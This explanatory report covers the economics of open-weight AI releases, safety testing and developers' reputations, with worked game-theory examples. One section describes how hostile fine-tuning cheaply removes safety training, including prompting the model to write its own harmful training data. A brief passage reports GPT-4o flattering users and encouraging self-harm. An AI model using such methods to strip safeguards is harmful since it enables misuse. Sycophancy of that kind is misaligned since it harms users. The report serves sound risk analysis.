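# Why AI developers release open-weight models, and how safety testing and criticism affect their reputations

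## What an open-weight release is and what it commits a developer to

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer, the organisation that trained it, publishes the weights, usually on a public site such as Hugging Face. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while most of Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models are open-weight.

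Developers were publishing model weights before there was a commercial market for AI. RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include Amazon and Google, says in its essay *How to Think About Open Weight Models* that the image-recognition network AlexNet came with open weights in 2012, as did OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. OpenAI at first withheld the weights of GPT-2, citing spam and offensive output among its reasons, but published them nine months later. Closed release became common as companies saw how much money they might make from scarce models, but open release continued, and 51% of the 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in September 2026 were open in some form.

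At first glance, it is puzzling that developers keep releasing open-weight models. Leading models are very expensive to train, and a developer often earns nothing from the people who download its model and cannot take a release back.

### Weights, hosted services and open source

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes them as the parameters that govern how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without the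 developer's help or knowledge.

People who download a model's weights still need hardware that can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them at a time, which is far beyond a home computer. Most people who use a model of that size therefore rent it from a company that runs it for them. Artificial Analysis's *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten* lists 22 providers for this model, including Databricks.

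Access to AI systems ranges from closed to open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range that starts with systems only a company's own staff can use, continues through hosted access and access by API (a channel through which other software sends requests to the developer's servers), and ends with the release of weights, data and code without restriction. With staged access, a developer moves along this range by letting a few people use the model first, watching what they do with it, and widening access later. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Vetted security partners tried the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai broadened access and offered an API, and it released the full weights last. Z.ai co-wrote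 that framework, so the account is partly the company's own.

A delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights does not prove that anyone was testing its safety. RedMonk thinks such delays once came largely from safety reviews and now more often have commercial motives. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken 100 days or more, when they have published at all.

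In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate the model as well as run it. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, meet that standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models come close, with much but not all of their data published. Most famous "open" models fall well short of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that certifies open-source licences, and found that none supplied the required account of training data.

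The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which cover OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 among others, let people use, change, sell and redistribute a model so long as they keep the licence notice. Other developers write their own licences, which Lambert does not count as open source. Companies that sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion.

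### Fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, or a university might fine-tune one on text in a language that commercial developers neglect. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, as the original training did, but needs far less data and computing power. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model or builds a product on it is a downstream developer.

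To make a model safe, developers train it on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general. This behavior is stored only in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove it by training the model on examples in which it complies. Developers of closed models also use separate programs to filter out dangerous questions and answers, but a person running a model at home can leave those programs out.

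An attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and for little money. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have repeatedly undone the best safety training. Methods designed to resist tampering have lasted several hundred steps at most when attacked by people other than their inventors. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker can prompt the safety-trained model to write the harmful examples used in fine-tuning, so there is no need to collect them. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards by accident.

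The most promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never acquires the knowledge and an attacker has nothing to uncover. Models trained on filtered data have resisted hostile fine-tuning much better than models patched after training. But Casper and colleagues describe both experiments in which filtering reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and an attempt on gpt-oss that did not work. A model that lacked this knowledge could still answer questions about biological threats when a user supplied a textbook or scientific paper.

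A model's size offers only limited protection. Fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware and skill, but once one capable team strips the safeguards and publishes the result, people with no skill can download it. Public sites already host thousands of text models with their safeguards removed.

### What a developer gives up and what it keeps

The most obvious loss is income. A developer that hosts a closed model charges for every request. Once the weights are public, other companies can offer the same model for less, and large customers can run it themselves without paying a fee for each request.

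The developer also cannot see who uses a downloaded copy or how they use it. On its own service, it can check who customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It cannot enforce watermarking on downloaded copies either, since users can run the model without the software that adds watermarks, and fine-tuning can remove watermarks built into the weights.

An open-weight release differs from most other product decisions because the developer cannot undo it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but could not withdraw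 the copies people had already downloaded. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but downstream developers can ignore it. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives this permanence as a reason for governments to treat misuse of open weights as a shared problem, because the copies cross borders.

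Despite these losses, the developer still has its hosted version, which may be faster or more convenient than anything a customer could set up. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (pieces of words) for Kimi K3, up from $4 for the earlier K2.6, so publishing weights evidently did not force the company to sell its own service cheaply. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and also rents the model out through its cloud service Bedrock. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a faster version running on Amazon's own chips is in limited preview.

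A licence gives a developer less control than it appears to. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but to enforce such a right a developer has to find the user and, if necessary, sue. Courts have tested few of these terms. RedMonk notes that it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all. If it does not, licences built on copyright have little legal basis.

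The developer's name also stays on the model, and some companies have tried to extend it to what others build from the model. Meta's licence for Llama 4 required downstream developers to display "Built with Llama" and to put "Llama" in the names of derived models. Lambert remarks that people have mostly not followed branding rules like these. When they do, the developer's reputation can rise or fall with products it has never seen. A developer's reputational payoff is what it gains or loses because customers, recruits, officials or the public think better or worse of it. After an open release, much of that payoff depends on what other people do with the model.

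### What "safety-tested" can mean

A release is safety-tested if the developer checked the model for harmful behaviour or dangerous capability beforehand and published the results, often in a model card, a document describing the model's uses, limits and test scores. The testing can differ considerably between releases described this way.

Developers most often test the model as shipped. Testers ask it dangerous questions and count how often it refuses, or give it hacking or biology tasks and score its answers. The results come close to what users of a closed model will encounter, but they set only a lower limit on what an open-weight model can do, because anyone who downloads the weights may remove the refusals.

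Alternatively, the developer may have retrained its own model to be harmful and then tested it, to estimate what an attacker could do with the weights. This is called worst-case fine-tuning, or "malicious fine-tuning" by OpenAI. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary before an open-weight release, but published examples are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

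In other cases, outsiders did the testing. Their independence makes the results more credible, but they may have examined only the model as released, and they often start after the weights are public, too late to affect the release. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found mixed safeguards. The model would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, though it seemed harder to hijack than some other Chinese models. A developer takes a larger risk with its reputation by inviting outsiders to test a model before release than by leaving them to test it afterwards.

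### Who releases weights, and how far behind they are

At the end of 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and MiniMax all publish weights. In the United States, the chipmaker Nvidia releases Nemotron, Google releases Gemma, Meta has Muse Spark Open, and the startup Thinking Machines has Inkling. Amazon joined them with Ergo, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Mistral, in France, also publishes weights.

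Several of these companies keep their best models closed. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away the smaller Gemma, and OpenAI does much the same with its GPT models and gpt-oss. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Developers decide how open to make each model, so a general belief in openness or secrecy cannot fully explain their decisions.

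The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Each model's lag grows daily, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. Earlier releases show no steady trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026.

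Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at four months in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model in cybersecurity, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions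 they have seen.

These figures compare only publicly available models. Raschka acknowledges that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably larger. The gap matters for safety as well as sales, because a release well behind the frontier adds little to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Tse and colleagues would use this addition, the release's marginal risk, to decide how much testing it needs.

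Amazon's release of Ergo shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motive. In late 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon released Ergo with open weights. Amazon (2026) said that customers wanted control over their AI, including the freedom to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. The company also rents out computing and designs chips, which may both become more valuable when good models are free, and it had Chinese rivals to respond to. Any of these could have motivated the release, and so could the wish to be seen as a serious developer. Which gains and losses, including reputational ones, explain why developers release the weights of some models and withhold others?

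## Economic models of the decision to release weights

Economists faced a similar puzzle around 2000, when companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard were investing in software that anyone could copy. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) studied four projects, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, and argued that self-interest could explain much of the apparent generosity. Later economists have adapted their reasoning to AI models, adding the cost of running a model, the work of fine-tuning it and government regulation.

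### Reputation and outside help

Programmers who write good open-source code can win job offers, investment and the respect of their peers. Lerner and Tirole call this the signalling incentive. It is stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals talent. Open code meets these conditions better than closed code because outsiders can read it, see who wrote each part and judge how hard the problem was, whereas they can only see whether a closed program works. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all shown their talent in open source before they raised money.

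Lerner and Tirole's theory is mostly about the reputations of individuals. A company benefits indirectly, because talented people like to work where others can see what they do. But this visibility also shows rivals whom to poach, which is partly why Apple stopped crediting its key programmers. Lerner and Tirole mention the company's own public image only in a footnote, where they suggest that public relations may be another motive. Their theory therefore gives more reason to expect that researchers will press for open releases than that the public will admire their employer.

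Weights also reveal less about individual talent than code does. Outsiders can measure a model's performance, but they cannot tell from the weights whose idea made it work. A technical paper published with the weights is more useful for showing who contributed the idea.

Companies also hoped that outsiders would improve their software. Users of open code fix bugs and adapt it to their needs, and students who learn on it start their first jobs already trained. But when Netscape published part of its web browser's code in 1998 under the name Mozilla, outside developers posted only about two dozen contributions in the first year. Outsiders could not easily work on one part of the program alone because the parts depended heavily on each other. Programmers also doubted Netscape's commitment, because it held back much of the code and at first wanted a licence that would let it move their contributions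 into a closed product.

An AI model is even harder for outsiders to improve piece by piece, because its weights do not divide into parts that people can correct and send back. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, argue that outsiders help indirectly. They fine-tune the model and build products on it, and the developer learns from their work when it trains the next one. In the paper's preliminary estimates, more of the value of openness comes from these later gains than from immediate revenue.

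Publishing weights solves part of Netscape's problem, since the developer cannot take them back. But users, including companies that build on a release, have no assurance that the next model will also be open.

### Complements

A complement is a product that gains value when another becomes cheap or common. Computer chips and operating systems are complements, so Lerner and Tirole reason that Intel would earn more if Linux, which is free, replaced Windows on personal computers. They compare Hewlett-Packard's release of some of its code to giving away razors to sell blades, with the company's consulting services as the blades.

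A release of this kind pays when it adds more profit to the complement than it takes away from the product itself. If a cloud company could earn $50 million by selling access to a closed model, it should release the weights only if doing so would add more than that to its profit from renting out computers. Lerner and Tirole conclude that a company is most tempted to release when it is too small to compete or has fallen far behind the leader, since it has few sales to lose.

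The idea that developers release weights when they fall behind fits the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, but it does not explain why Google releases Gemma alongside Gemini. The argument from complements fits Nvidia's release of Nemotron and Amazon's release of Ergo, though that may not be why either company released its model.

The developer must also capture enough of the extra demand. Many companies host Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, and can earn money from a model that Moonshot paid to train. Lerner and Tirole expected this free-riding to limit what companies would spend on open software. A developer has more reason to release a model if it sells a complement that rivals cannot easily copy, such as a specialised chip, than if it sells hosting, which many companies can offer.

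In the working paper *Open (?) AI*, Leisten (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. A company, called the founder, builds a general-purpose model, and applications can be close to that model or highly specialised. If the model is closed, the founder also designs the applications and sells access. If it is open, outside developers fine-tune and run it for free. The founder then gives up sales of access but no longer has to do all the fine-tuning, and it earns money from a complementary service. According to Jamison and Yu's summary, open release can be more profitable when services such as hosting or partnerships with large companies earn enough, and when outside applications increase demand for those services.

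Leisten also finds that the profitable choice may not be the best for society. Outside developers fine-tune for their own purposes, so open models are often too specialised, while closed models are too general. Both arrangements produce more models than would be best for society.

A large company may also give away a model to hurt its rivals. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect established companies to use their control of complementary assets to keep newcomers in subordinate roles. They think the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness to hurt other giants. Such a company could gain from a release even if its own complement sold no better, as long as its rivals lost more.

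### A game between a developer and a specialist

Neither complements nor rivalry gives reputation a definite place in the calculation. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, include it as a number in a game between a developer and a specialist, a downstream developer who adapts the model to a particular use. The developer has already trained a model with starting performance α₀. The game then has four steps:

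1. A regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source, θ, and a penalty p for models that fall short.
2. The developer and the specialist bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from closed access.
3. The developer chooses the model's openness, ω. A value near 0 means a closed model, and 1 means that the developer publishes everything, including the training data, with no restrictions on use.
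4. The specialist improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁, and the finished product earns revenue equal to α₁.

An open-weight model whose training data stay secret falls somewhere below 1 on this scale. The two players' payoffs are:

Developer: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω < θ

Specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The first bracket is the developer's income. As the model becomes more open, a reputational gain, ε, replaces the developer's share of the revenue, δ. Qiu and colleagues let ε range from 0 to 1. The term α₀ω is the cost of preparing a release, including documentation and managing safety risks, and it rises with both openness and performance. The last term, c, is the cost of running the model, which the developer pays if the model is closed and the specialist pays if it is open.

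The specialist keeps all the revenue from a fully open model but only part of it from a closed one. The cost of improving the model rises with the square of the improvement, so each further improvement costs more than the last. This cost is divided by the model's openness, ω, which makes improvements cheap on an open model and almost impossible on a closed one.

We can find the specialist's best choice by comparing the benefit of a little more performance with its cost. Each extra unit brings the specialist 1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω after running costs, while the cost of improvement rises by 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω. The specialist stops when the two are equal, which gives

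α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

If running the model would cost more than the specialist could earn from it, the specialist stays out. The developer can predict the specialist's response, so it chooses ω knowing how much improvement will follow.

Suppose the developer's share δ is 0.3, the running cost c is 0.1 and there is no penalty. The specialist will add 0.45 to the performance of a fully open model but only 0.036 if ω is 0.1. A weak model with α₀ = 0.2 and a large reputational gain, ε = 0.6, therefore reaches a performance of 0.65 if the developer opens it fully. The developer gains 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 in reputation and pays 0.2 for the release, which leaves 0.19. If ω is 0.1, performance reaches 0.236, and the developer's income of 0.078 less costs of 0.041 leaves about 0.04. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

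| Starting performance (α₀) | Reputational gain (ε) | Developer's payoff if fully open (ω = 1) | Developer's payoff if nearly closed (ω = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.53 | 0.29 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's profits. A reputational gain that is large enough to make full openness the better of the two choices for a weak model can be too small for a strong one. With these values, ε has to exceed about 0.36 for the weak model and about 0.96, close to the maximum, for the strong model. Once starting performance passes about 2.4, even the maximum ε is too small.

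The specialist does better with an open model in every case. In the second row, it earns about 0.38 if the weak model is fully open and 0.16 if it is nearly closed. The two players together would therefore gain from openness, but the developer would lose and has no way to collect a share of the specialist's gain. A complement such as hosting could let the developer collect a share.

Qiu and colleagues also let the developer choose intermediate levels of openness and bargain over δ. They find that developers generally prefer to close a model as its starting performance rises, because a stronger model can earn subscription and licence income without a specialist's help. A weak model with little reputational value may be partly open, since too few people would pay full price for it. They see Google as an example, since it releases less capable open models alongside its best closed ones.

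### Release costs and blame

The result for strong models depends heavily on the assumed cost of a full release. In the example, this cost is 2 units, as much as the model's entire starting performance. The developer of the strong model therefore keeps it nearly closed, even though reputation is worth twice as much per unit of performance as the developer's share of closed revenue (0.6 against 0.3). If a full release cost a fifth as much, the developer would earn 1.07 from full openness and 0.45 from near closure, and would open the strong model too.

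It is hard to say which cost is more realistic. Uploading weights is cheap, and writing a model card need not become much more expensive as models improve. But careful testing for dangerous capabilities does become more demanding, especially if it includes worst-case fine-tuning. In this game, such testing can only discourage a release, because it raises the cost without changing ε. If people think better of developers that publish their tests, then ε should depend on testing, and the game leaves out a reason to test.

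The game also has no term for blame. The release cost covers managing safety risks beforehand, but the developer's payoff doesn't fall if somebody later uses the model to write malware or make sexual images of a real person. The value of reputation can be zero but never negative. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety risks that their two-player game omits.

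If the release instead damages the developer's reputation (ε = −0.2), the developer's payoff from the weak model is −0.33 if fully open and 0.02 if nearly closed. For the strong model, the payoffs are −2.49 and 0.13. Full openness always loses money when ε is zero or negative, because the developer gives up its revenue and still pays for the release.

The developer of an open model gains from every improvement the specialist makes if ε is positive, but loses from each one if ε is negative, because it earns nothing from the better product and takes more of the blame. A negative ε would suit a case in which the "specialist" is someone fine-tuning the model for crime. Most models attract both helpful and harmful users, and the single number ε has to represent the balance between them.

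Blame can change the developer's decision even when it is much smaller than credit. If the weak model earns its developer 0.6 in credit, blame of about 0.25 lowers ε enough to make near closure the better choice. The developer might then regret its open release even if people admire it on the whole for releasing the model.

The game also ignores the blame that developers of closed models get for bad outputs, because it counts reputation only in proportion to openness. A developer should therefore consider the extra blame that comes with publishing the weights. This could be large, because the developer cannot withdraw a published model or close an abuser's account, or small, if the public blames the person who removed the safeguards. Estimating it requires evidence of how much real incidents have harmed developers.

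### Exemptions for open models

Governments can give developers another reason to release weights by exempting open models from rules that apply to closed ones. According to Qiu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements. In their game, the cost of meeting such requirements is the penalty p, which a developer pays only if its model is less open than the threshold θ. An exemption therefore works much like a payment for openness.

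A penalty for less than full openness matters most to a developer that is nearly indifferent between full openness and near closure. If ε is 0.35 in the earlier example, the developer of the weak model earns 0.028 from full openness and 0.031 from near closure. A penalty of 0.02 reduces the payoff from near closure to 0.011, so the developer fully opens the model.

For the strong model with ε = 0.6, no penalty can make the developer choose full openness, because it would lose 0.53 by doing so and can avoid any loss by not releasing the model. A small penalty just reduces its profit from a closed model, and a large one leads it not to release the model. A lower openness threshold could still change its behaviour. If the regulator accepted ω = 0.2 as open, the developer would earn 0.18 by complying, and a penalty of 0.25 would be enough to make that its best choice. But a model with ω = 0.2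 may not have downloadable weights.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust both the threshold and the penalty as models improve. When a model's starting performance is low, a well-chosen rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off, because the specialist improves the open model enough to increase the revenue they share. When starting performance is high, a rule can at most move money from the developer to the specialist. If the threshold is out of reach, the penalty makes both worse off and the model stays closed.

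Whether an exemption for open-source models gives developers a reason to publish weights depends on the legal definition of open source. Singapore's framework for generative AI, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, expects an open-source model to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it. Few well-known open-weight models would qualify, because their developers seldom disclose that much about training data. Under such a definition, a developer that does not intend to publish its data would not gain the exemption by publishing its weights.

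Qiu and colleagues say that the European exemption also does not cover open-source products that make money. A company that releases a model in order to sell something alongside it might then lose the exemption, depending on how regulators interpret the rule. Companies with the clearest commercial reasons to release weights may therefore benefit least from the law.

### Openness now and customers later

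Qiu and colleagues' game has no rival developers, which makes its prediction about strong models hard to apply. Models improve every year, so if nothing else changed, the game predicts that developers would keep more and more of them closed. Yet Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than any closed model of two years before. A model's performance relative to its current rivals probably matters more than its absolute performance.

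Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a rival and a second period. In the first period, the incumbent is the only developer offering a model, and it chooses how open to make the model and whether to charge a high or low fee for its use. A downstream developer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model into a product. In the second period, another developer enters with a competing model at the low fee, and the downstream developer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

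Openness affects this later choice in opposite ways. It makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the downstream developer uses it more and learns its strengths and faults. That experience makes it cheaper to stay. But the code, configurations and tools that the incumbent publishes also make the rival's model easier to adopt. The downstream developer stays if

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁,

where Q₁ is its use of the model in the first period, η₁ is the incumbent's openness in that period, and k measures how much its experience lowers the cost of staying. Xu and colleagues call this learning effect a data flywheel.

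The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under "Harvest", it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and accepts that its customer will leave. Under "Defend", it charges the high fee but limits openness just enough to keep the customer. Under "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that the incumbent can be more open than under "Defend" and still keep the customer.

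Which strategy is best depends on k. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which each unit of use earns the downstream developer 5, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, the adaptation cost parameter is 1 and openness can be at most 1.5. Their formulas then give these profits for the incumbent over the two periods:

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the most profitable strategy |
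|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | 8.05 | 7.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

When customers learn little that is specific to the model, the incumbent would have to keep too much secret to retain them, so it opens the model and earns what it can now. When they learn somewhat more, restricting the model to retain them becomes worthwhile. When they learn a great deal, their experience keeps them from switching, so the incumbent can be open again. Equally open releases could therefore come from a developer that expects to lose its customers or from one that expects to keep them.

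If k is 0.25 and a law requires full openness, the incumbent can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge the low fee and switches to Harvest. First-period use falls from 5.1 to 3.1 because the fee goes up, even though the model is more open. Second-period use rises from 12.9 to 14.1 because the rival's model is now easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society is greater than the later gain. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model.

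In the same analysis, a developer that owns the company building the product charges itself no fee, has no customer to lose and chooses full openness. This resembles the argument from complements, since the developer earns its money from the finished product. However, the merged company may miss out on a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt, and the merger can reduce its profit when learning is weak.

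Xu and colleagues' economic model fits some open-weight releases better than others because it assumes that the incumbent can charge a high fee for a fully open AI model. They have in mind developers such as Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also sells access to them. Charging a high fee is difficult when a permissive licence lets competitors host the AI model, but a restrictive licence, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K3, can help protect the fee.

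Xu and colleagues also assume that the competing models are about equally capable, and they leave out reputation. A developer that wanted to impress recruits would have another reason to release its weights, while one that feared blame would have a reason to withhold them. Either decision could look to outsiders like an attempt to keep customers.

Growing use of an open model and low fees would be consistent with Dominate, but Xu and colleagues warn that better performance, complementary products or marketing could produce the same pattern. They suggest measuring the learning effect directly by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing their costs of adapting that model and a rival's to a new task.

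## When publishing safety tests can raise a developer's reputation

Careful testing costs money and can delay a release, but it lets the developer fix faults before customers find them, even if it publishes nothing. Publishing the results brings a further benefit only if customers, officials or recruits then think better of the company. Economists explain when that will happen using signalling theory, which covers what people can learn from a costly act, and disclosure theory, which deals with what they can infer when a company stays silent.

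### Signalling

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify productive applicants before hiring them. In his example, education does not make anyone more productive, but productive people can get it with less effort and money. Employers can therefore use it to tell applicants apart.

The same numbers work for AI developers. Suppose customers will pay 2 for a model from a careful developer and 1 for a model from a careless one. Publishing a test programme of size y costs the careless developer y and the careful developer y/2. If customers treat anyone who publishes a programme of size y* as careful, the careless developer will not publish when 2 − y* < 1, and the careful one will publish when 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold if y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, publishing would leave the careful developer with 1.25 and the careless one with 0.5, while either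 could have 1 by publishing nothing. If the programme cost both developers the same, they would make the same choice, and customers could not tell them apart however expensive the programme was.

Running a standard set of dangerous questions through a model probably costs careful and careless developers about the same. But a careless developer is more likely to get a bad score, and must then publish it, pay to fix the model, or lie. Testing can therefore signal that a developer is careful if the test is hard to pass without real care and lying is risky.

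Some tests do not meet this condition. A weak model will pass a test of hacking ability however careless its developer is, because it cannot hack. With worst-case fine-tuning, a reassuring result may even be easier for a careless developer to get, because it can make a half-hearted attempt to turn the model harmful and report that the attempt failed. Readers need to know how hard the developer tried, or to see whether someone else can make the same model more harmful.

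*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to keep its word. A company can send such a signal by publicly promising to test its models, or by spending money it can't recover on test facilities. It can also commit to future expenses, such as continuing verification, or invest up front in something that may repay it over time, such as a model that is easier to interpret.

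By Spence's standard, a promise to test is informative only if breaking it would harm the developer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on their promises, concluded that such commitments need to be clearly defined and publicly verifiable. An expensive test facility is also weak evidence that a rich company is careful, because the company could easily afford one for show. Publishing weights commits a developer more firmly, since outsiders can look for faults in the model for as long as copies exist. That should worry a careless developer more than a careful one, but only if the careless developer cares about its reputation.

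### When a developer's own word is enough

AI developers release models repeatedly, so they can build a reputation for honesty. Spence assumed that job applicants could not, because they seldom return to the same market. In *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) studied 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards. Sellers could grade a card's condition themselves for free, pay an independent company to grade it, or make no claim. Sellers with better reputations were more likely to grade their own cards, and their self-graded cards sold for more. Independent grading was more common for valuable cards and among sellers with weaker reputations.

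Kido and Ohtsubo explain this with a simple model. A good card is worth V, a bad one is worth nothing, and a share π₀ of cards are good. The owner of a bad card can sell it without any claim for π₀V. By calling it good, the owner gets V but loses φρ when the buyer complains, where ρ is the seller's reputation and φ is how much a detected lie costs for each unit of reputation. Lying does not pay as long as

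V < φρ/(1 − π₀).

With the paper's values of φ = 0.5 and π₀ = 0.3, buyers can believe a seller with a perfect reputation (ρ = 1) about cards worth up to 0.71, but a seller with half that reputation only about cards worth up to 0.36. Above these limits, buyers have reason to doubt the seller's word, and hiring a grader becomes worthwhile once a card is valuable enough.

If AI works similarly, people may accept a well-known developer's own tests for everyday faults, while a new company would gain more from outside testing. Even a famous developer might need outsiders to back a very high-stakes claim, such as that its AI cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. But a card buyer soon sees the card, whereas a false safety claim could go unnoticed for months. The eBay data also show that independently graded cards sold for less when the seller had a better reputation, which the model does not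 predict.

### Safetywashing

A developer can also publish accurate scores that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting gains in a model's general capability as gains in safety. They gave several dozen language models capability scores based on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

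Scores on many of the safety tests closely followed the models' general capability. Among chat models, the correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers in conversation match human preferences. It was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" scores on such tests just by training a larger model. In Spence's terms, high scores would be easier for a more capable developer to get, whether or not it was more careful.

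The models in the study are now old, and the correlations do not show that any company set out to mislead people. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. But readers can use their method to check whether a published score measures anything about safety that a capability score does not.

### Why silence can be suspicious

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but can say as little as he likes. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion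 about a salesman who can hide facts but not falsify them, if the buyer can tell when something is missing.

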